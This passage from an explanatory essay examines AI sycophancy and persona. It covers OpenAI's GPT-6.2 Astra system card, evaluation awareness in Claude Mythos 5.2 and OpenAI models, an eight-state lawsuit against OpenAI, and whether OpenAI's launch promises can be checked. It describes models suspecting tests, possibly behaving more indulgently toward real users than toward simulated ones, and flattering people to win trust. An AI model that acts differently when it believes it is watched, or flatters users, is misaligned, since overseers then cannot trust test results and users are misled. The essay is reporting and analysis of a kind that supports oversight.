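His collection can't show how common the complaints were, because his readers follow AI closely and tend to give new models demanding work. Most ChatGPT users probably met a different persona, since in October OpenAI used GPT-6 Sol and Luna for ordinary chats and an Astra model only for the "Pro" option. Still, Altman's statement supports the critics' main point that the model was unpleasant to work with.

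The launch claims and the complaints are compatible, because Altman promised intelligence and the critics mostly agreed that Astra had it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, prominently covers the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also has a section on "blocker deception", one of the tests that OpenAI groups under deceptive interactions with users. A model could do well in all these areas and still exhaust the person using it. Outsiders could read the card promptly, whereas OpenAI published GPT-4o's card three months after launch. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new card section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, four days after it appeared.

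### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is in a test. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The company said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

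OpenAI made a similar concession six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, when it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

Both companies focused mainly on high-stakes behaviour, such as whether a model respects restrictions on what it may do. Nobody has shown that a model flatters people less when it detects signs of a test, but this is plausible because simulated users can be easy to recognise. For example, a model might recognise an oddly tidy story about loneliness and medication as a likely test and recommend a doctor, but be more indulgent with a real person who rambles and changes the subject.

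OpenAI's August results give no sign of this. If suspicion had hidden a fault, the simulated conversations should have looked better than the real ones. Instead, the self-harm score fell in simulation, while the online trial showed no change. OpenAI could investigate further with its deployment simulations, since their prompts at least come from real people.

### Eight states sue

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

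The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate human compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI violated state consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of lying to Iowans and described ChatGPT as "pretending to be their fake friend."

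The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. Part of the litigation has little to do with persona. Some demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) covers the hacking accusations.

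OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and stricter model behaviour for teenagers. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*) and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

OpenAI introduced several of its protections only in 2026. In January it began using software to estimate which users were under 18, in May it let adults name a trusted contact for emergencies, and in August it launched ChatGPT for Teens. These measures are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes. They are a weaker defense against claims about people who used earlier versions, and they don't address the allegation that OpenAI made the default persona agreeable to win trust.

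The public record supports parts of that allegation. OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT as warmer and more enjoyable, and employees told the Times that the flattering GPT-4o update had scored well on how often users returned. But warmth is a legitimate selling point, and none of this proves that managers wanted users to trust ChatGPT more than they should. Internal messages about why OpenAI chose one version over another would be much stronger evidence.

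The claim about disclosure may depend on where a company has to put a warning. On 6 August, OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had become significantly worse on its self-harm test. In that day's release note for ChatGPT users, it promised more reliable facts and more focused answers but did not mention the decline. OpenAI could argue that it had published the result, and the states could respond that hardly any parent reads a system card.

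*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the states' approach as the same consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta, although 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the new suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and there were already dozens of private suits.

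By early December the eight cases were less than two months old, and their claims remained allegations.

### Whether outsiders can check OpenAI's promise

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch. Outsiders can't verify that promise, though they can verify some of the other commitments OpenAI made at the same time.

OpenAI's commitment to announce even subtle updates is the easiest to check. Its release notes for 2026 are far more detailed than its notes on GPT-4o, but they have gaps. On 4 February, OpenAI disclosed that it had shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January, and that it had cut one of the settings by mistake. The notes have no entry for 10 January. The change affected speed and effort, not tone, but it shows that users may learn of a change only when the company decides to tell them.

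OpenAI also promised to explain the known limitations of its updates, but its 2026 announcements of tone changes list improvements and almost no drawbacks. The system cards disclose more, but OpenAI did not publish one with every update.

The commitment to test for sycophancy before each release is harder to assess because the May, August and September cards have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI could be running the tests without publishing the scores.

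OpenAI has not named a version that it held back because of its personality. This doesn't show that it broke its promise to block such launches, because a company would have little reason to publicise a model that never reached users, and the staff conversations that might have stopped one are private.

OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two closest public cases. Sol's score on a safety test had declined significantly, and in Astra's case the chief executive said the models were not yet nice enough to work with. Neither release broke the promise, since OpenAI had committed only to considering such problems, and an irritating manner is much less serious than encouraging a delusion. But they show that a known weakness in behaviour is not enough to stop a launch.

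Outsiders could verify the promise only if OpenAI set its limits before testing a model, recorded what its testers said, and let someone independent see which versions it rejected and why. The states' subpoenas of June 2026 and the new lawsuits could reveal some of these records. The file on GPT-5.6 Sol would be especially useful because it should show who compared the worse self-harm score with the reassuring online trial, and what result would have led them to delay the release.
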